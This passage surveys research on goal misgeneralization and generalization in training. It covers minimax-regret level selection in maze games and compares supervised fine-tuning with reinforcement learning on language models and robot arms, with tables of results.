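Training on more levels makes it harder for a policy to memorise each one, but it doesn't help the policy separate the applicability condition from a proxy cue if the level generator always produces the two together. This is why agents trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels still ran past the coin. If the lamp fails to match the lock in a share $\alpha$ of $n$ training buildings, the robot can learn to tell them apart only from those $\alpha n$ buildings, so a hundred buildings with $\alpha=0.01$ are more useful for this than a million with $\alpha=0$.

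### Why training neglects rare counterexamples

In practice $\alpha$ is often small but not zero. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study this case. They compare a true goal $R$, such as reaching the cheese in a maze, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the top-left corner, and sort levels into two kinds:

- In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner.
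- In a *$C$-distinguishing* level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible score on the true goal.

The shortfall is the policy's regret. For a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$, where $V^R$ is the average score, the regret is

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Suppose a mouse scores 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of training levels. One policy always runs to the corner. Another looks for the cheese but gets lost on 2 per cent of attempts, wherever the cheese is.

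| Policy | Average score in training | Highest regret in any level | Score if the cheese is never in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to the corner | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| Looks for the cheese | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average score, so it favours the policy that runs to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Real training stops short of the best possible average, say within $\varepsilon$ of it. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one policy within that margin pursues the proxy goal everywhere. When the share of distinguishing levels rises to $\beta$ after training, that policy falls more than $\beta C$ short. The theorem shows that such a policy exists within the margin, but not that training will produce it.

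*Minimax regret* training looks instead for the policy whose regret is lowest on the mixture of levels $\Lambda$ that is worst for it:

$$\min_\pi\max_\Lambda G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum on this measure falls at most $\varepsilon$ short under any mixture of levels, however rare the distinguishing levels were in training. This holds when the policy can observe the whole level, because a perfect policy then has zero regret on every level, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of it has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on each. If something important is hidden, like the bolt in the door frame, even the best policy has some regret and the guarantee is looser.

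Training on the levels with the lowest scores would not work as well. In some mazes the cheese may be walled off, so every policy scores 0 and the mouse would learn nothing from practicing there. The mouse's regret in such a maze is also 0, because no policy could do better.

### Choosing levels by regret

No program can compute the worst mixture exactly in a large game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations, robust prioritised level replay and ACCEL, which both keep a store of high-regret levels:

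1. Draw new levels from the ordinary generator, run the current policy in them and estimate its regret.
2. Keep the levels with the highest estimates in a store of fixed size.
3. At other times, draw levels from the store, train the policy on them with PPO and update the estimates.
4. In ACCEL only, make small random edits to the levels just used for training, and store the edited levels if their regret is high.

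As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, mazes with the cheese outside the corner have high regret, so they stay in the store and the mouse often trains on them. Once it learns to find the cheese there, their regret drops and other mazes replace them. This process doesn't require anyone to identify the corner as a proxy.

The experiments used three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, but in distinguishing levels the two were in different places. The third was a version of the keys-and-chests game, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing ones. The researchers varied $\alpha$ from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested every policy only on distinguishing levels.

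For agents to learn the intended goal, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels had to include about 10 per cent of levels that distinguished that goal from the proxy goal in the corner and keys games, and about 1 per cent in the dish game. With fewer, the agents scored well in training but skilfully pursued the proxy goal in the test. In CoinRun, 2 per cent had been enough, so no single percentage is safe for every game.

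Choosing levels by regret lowered these thresholds in most cases. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly at an $\alpha$ of 1 per cent. When given the exact best possible score for each level, ACCEL generalised correctly in all three games at every non-zero $\alpha$ tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

### Where choosing by regret failed

That exact knowledge came from an algorithm that solves each maze, and most real tasks have no such algorithm. The practical alternative is to estimate regret as the agent's highest score so far in a level minus its current average there. For example, if a level has three chests and the agent now always opens one but has never opened more, the estimated regret is 0 although the true regret is 2, so the level drops out of the store.

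This happened in the keys game, where the levels that matter have few chests and an agent rarely does well in them by luck. ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. Editing levels seems to have hurt its performance, because misleading estimates guided the edits.

Regret-based training also can't amplify levels that never occur. At $\alpha=0$ the methods had no distinguishing levels to store, and ACCEL's usual edits could not create any. When the researchers allowed edits that could create them, ACCEL prevented the failure even at $\alpha=0$. So designers need a generator that can change the proxy feature, though they don't need to know which feature it is. They also need the reward to be correct in the rare levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it is.

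Some policies learned only part of the condition. When the researchers kept a maze fixed and moved the cheese to 122 positions, policies from the better training methods found it in more of them. This comparison used one training run per setting.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning under a changed rule

An agent's training includes the levels it sees and the method it uses to learn from them. Developers of large models mostly choose between *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains an existing network to imitate recorded answers, and reinforcement learning.

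*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), a widely cited comparison, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open-weight model from Meta, on two tasks. In the first, a card game, the model must use arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt includes the rule each time. In the second, the model navigates city streets, using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Separate tests changed the city or the colour of the cards.

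Both methods started from the same model, which had already received some SFT, and used the same amount of computing power. The table shows percentage scores in the changed conditions.

| What changed | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of face cards, text input | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Value of face cards, image input | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Names of directions, text input | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
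| Names of directions, image input | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Colour of cards | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| City | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

Reinforcement learning helped in every row, though only slightly with the face cards. More strikingly, further imitation through SFT almost destroyed the starting model's ability to use "left" and "right", which had been quite good.

However, the two methods trained the model on different material. In reinforcement learning, the model made its own attempts and could revise each answer after a checking program responded. The score under the new card values rose by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one round and the same computing power, so part of the advantage came from the feedback. Reinforcement learning also failed without SFT first, because the untuned model's answers were too disorganised to earn rewards, and it could not undo the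 damage from too much SFT.

### Varying the instructions

A model trained under one fixed rule never has to read the rule. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that this explains most of the collapse, and that the training data causes it more than imitation does. They repeated the card experiment and added Sokoban, using 6-by-6 boards with one box. In training, the moves were always called "up", "down", "left" and "right". In the test, the prompt renamed them, for example to 1 for up and 2 for down.

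Lin and colleagues built a "fake" test to check what the failing models were doing. The prompt gave the new names, but the program accepted only the old ones, so a model that ignored the new names would pass and a confused model would still fail. The model trained on answers alone passed 93 per cent of the time.

They then trained the same model on the same kind of puzzles but replaced the four names with random words in every example. Other versions also learned from written reasoning. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The three figures in a cell are either for three sets of new names or for a larger board, a second box, and both together.

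| Training | Original test | New names | Harder puzzles | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0, 0, 0 | 64, 35, 19 | 93 |
| SFT on answers, varied names | 91 | 92, 89, 84 | 53, 33, 9 | 0 |
| SFT on reasoning | 100 | 73, 80, 22 | 53, 57, 28 | 3 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied names | 100 | 97, 98, 100 | 74, 58, 40 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 76, 69, 55 | 34, 36, 10 | 0 |

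Varying the names in training raised success on puzzles with new names from zero to above the level of reinforcement learning. Difficulty stayed the same in training, and success on harder puzzles did not improve.

The model trained by reinforcement learning wrote out its reasoning and had first received a little SFT on reasoning. SFT on reasoning with fixed names (third row) did about as well as that model on two of the three sets of new names. Much of the apparent gap between imitation and reinforcement learning therefore comes from whether the model was trained on bare answers or on reasoning.

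Lin and colleagues' case for plain imitation has some weaknesses. The imitating models learned from the reasoning of another model that had gone through reinforcement learning on each task, so they may have inherited some of the benefits of reinforcement learning. In Sokoban, the reinforcement learning rewarded the model for matching an expert's move, which makes it unusually similar to imitation. They also picked the best version of each model by its average score across these same tests, which inflates all the results.

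### Other explanations of the gap

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, propose that reinforcement learning filters its own data. Many versions of it draw a group of answers to each question and weight an answer with reward $r$ by

$$A=\frac{r-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}+\delta}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards and $\delta$ is a small constant. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every $A$ is 0 and the question has almost no effect on training. SFT learns from every question, including those the model always gets wrong.

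Separate runs of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used equal numbers of easy, medium or hard examples, for 100 steps each. Training on hard examples raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7.08 points but lowered it on artistic pictures of the same objects by 14.07 points. Training on medium examples raised both, by 7.26 and 1.35 points. With hard examples removed, SFT generalised better than reinforcement learning. The effect was much smaller when the model had to locate an object from a description, and none of the tasks involved a sequence of actions.

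Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, blame the loss function. SFT minimises $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the recorded word. The gradient of this is

$$\nabla(-\log p)=-\frac{\nabla p}{p}$$

so a word with $p=0.01$ gets a weight of 100 and a word with $p=0.5$ a weight of 2. Wu and colleagues multiply the loss by $p$, which cancels the division, and report better results than standard SFT in mathematics, programming and tasks with images. The two explanations may overlap, since hard examples are likely to contain many words the model finds improbable. Both remedies reduce the influence of recordings that are far from what the model would have done by itself.

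### The same comparison with a robot arm

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation learning with reinforcement learning on OpenVLA, using a simulated task in which a robot arm had to put an object on a plate. Both methods trained the same kind of add-on weights with the same 16 tables, 16 objects and range of positions. The imitation policy learned from 16,000 demonstrations by a motion-planning program, a number chosen because more demonstrations brought no further improvement. The reinforcement learning policy learned with PPO from a small reward for holding the right object and a larger one for placing it.

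The table gives success rates, with the share of each policy's training score in brackets.

| Condition | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| New table | 71.9% (92%) | 84.4% (90%) |
| Strong image noise | 50.5% (65%) | 66.7% (71%) |
| New wording | 67.2% (86%) | 89.1% (95%) |
| New object | 45.3% (58%) | 71.4% (76%) |
| Two familiar objects, one requested | 61.5% (79%) | 75.0% (80%) |
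| New starting pose of the arm | 33.9% (43%) | 79.7% (85%) |
| Object moved during the task | 28.6% (37%) | 74.5% (79%) |

Liu and colleagues describe the policies as comparable under training conditions, but their scores there differ by almost 16 points, so it is fairer to compare the share of that score each policy kept under new conditions than the raw scores. By that measure, reinforcement learning helped most when the arm or the object was somewhere unexpected, and hardly at all when the policy had to use the instruction to choose between two objects. If the grasping score counts only the requested object, as the reward does, the two policies picked up that object almost equally often in the two-object trials, at 79.7 and 82.3 per cent. With a new starting pose, the grasping scores were 64.6 and 91.7 per cent. Reinforcement learning thus mostly improved how the arm reached its target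 and recovered from errors, and did little for its choice of target.

Liu and colleagues think the wider coverage of the reinforcement learning data probably explains this, but they did not test it separately. The motion planner took efficient paths and never had to recover from a missed grasp, while the policy trained by reinforcement learning missed often and practised in a much larger part of the workspace.

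Later work supports the direction of the result more than its size. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeated the training and, by stopping early, got a better imitation policy from only 2,000 demonstrations, so the original policy was not the best that imitation could produce. This policy was still clearly worse than reinforcement learning. In *Qwen-VLA* (2026), reinforcement learning after SFT added 2.9 points in the simulator used for that training and 0.9 points on a test with moving objects.

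Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Succeed*, come closer to testing the role of coverage. They found that reinforcement learning narrows a policy's behaviour overall but leaves it with a wider variety of ways to succeed than SFT does. Adding a reward for succeeding in different ways raised average performance in changed conditions by a further 5.3 points for π0 and 2.0 for π0.5, so variety among successes seems to help, at least modestly.

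### One scene, several instructions

None of these methods does much to make a robot use its instruction if each training scene comes with a single task, because the robot can infer the task from the scene alone. Liu and colleagues' training scenes, for example, had only one object on the table. The obvious remedy is *counterfactual* data, which pairs the same scene with different instructions and the movements that each instruction requires.

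Suppose the ketchup is 10 cm to the left of the gripper and the milk is 10 cm to the right. If half the demonstrations go to each, a policy that ignores the instruction and minimises squared error will aim for the middle, and its average squared error will be 100 cm². A policy that uses the instruction can reduce this to 0. But if only 1 per cent of the training scenes contain such a pair, ignoring the instruction adds 1 cm² to the average over all scenes, and training may do little to improve the policy on those scenes, as with rare mazes.

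The random names in the Sokoban experiment are counterfactual data in text form, because the same board required a different answer depending on the prompt. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Glossop and colleagues that applies this idea to robot navigation by adding alternative instructions, and actions that match them, to existing recordings. A few scenes with counterfactual data may not be enough for robot arms, since Xie and Alanwar's policy used its instructions only in the kind of scene where it had needed them in training.

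Another approach removes the images for part of the training. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, first showed why that might help. They trained a policy on short movements such as "move upward to approach the target", then gave it an instruction with an image from the opposite movement. It moved in the instructed direction in 98 per cent of cases when the image matched, but in only 35 per cent of 100 cases when the image came from the opposite movement. Random movement would have given 50 per cent, so the image was overriding the words.

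They then cut existing demonstrations into 33,000 short movements, described each in words, and trained a policy on the words, the arm's position and the movements, without images. Mixing this image-free training with ordinary training before the final tasks raised average success on real robots by 45.0 points, to 83.3 per cent, compared with no such preparation. In simulation, the gains were 17.8 points on one set of tasks and 3.4 on LIBERO. Preparation without images also worked better than ordinary preparation with them. But a policy can't learn from words and movements alone which carton on the table is the milk, and these scores don't show whether it would fetch the milk in a scene where it had always fetched ketchup. To learn to choose objects based on the words, it still needs to train on scenes where different words refer to different objects.

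### Separating the causes

In the Sokoban experiment, the two models trained on answers had the same network, loss and kind of puzzle, and differed only in whether the names varied, so the variation must be what raised success with new names. No test of a finished model could support this causal claim. Someone who had tested only the model trained with fixed names would have seen that it kept using the old names, but could as easily have attributed this to imitation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments support a similar claim about $\alpha$, since they changed the share of distinguishing levels while keeping the game and the learning algorithm the same.

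Comparisons of imitation with reinforcement learning are harder to interpret because the loss, the feedback and the data all change at once. Two further experiments would help. One is to use reinforcement learning with varied names, which Lin, Sang and colleagues do not report. The other is to train an imitation policy on the successful runs of Liu and colleagues' reinforcement-learning policy. If the imitation policy then coped with a new starting pose as well as the reinforcement-learning policy, the wider data would be enough to explain the difference between the two methods. If it did not, the failures left out of those runs, or the reward itself, would have to matter.

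A better score after a change in training also doesn't show which condition the new policy follows, since the policy may have learned a proxy that fails less often. To find out, researchers still have to test the finished policy. Lin, Sang and colleagues did this by giving the retrained model the fake test, which it failed because it now used the names in the prompt.
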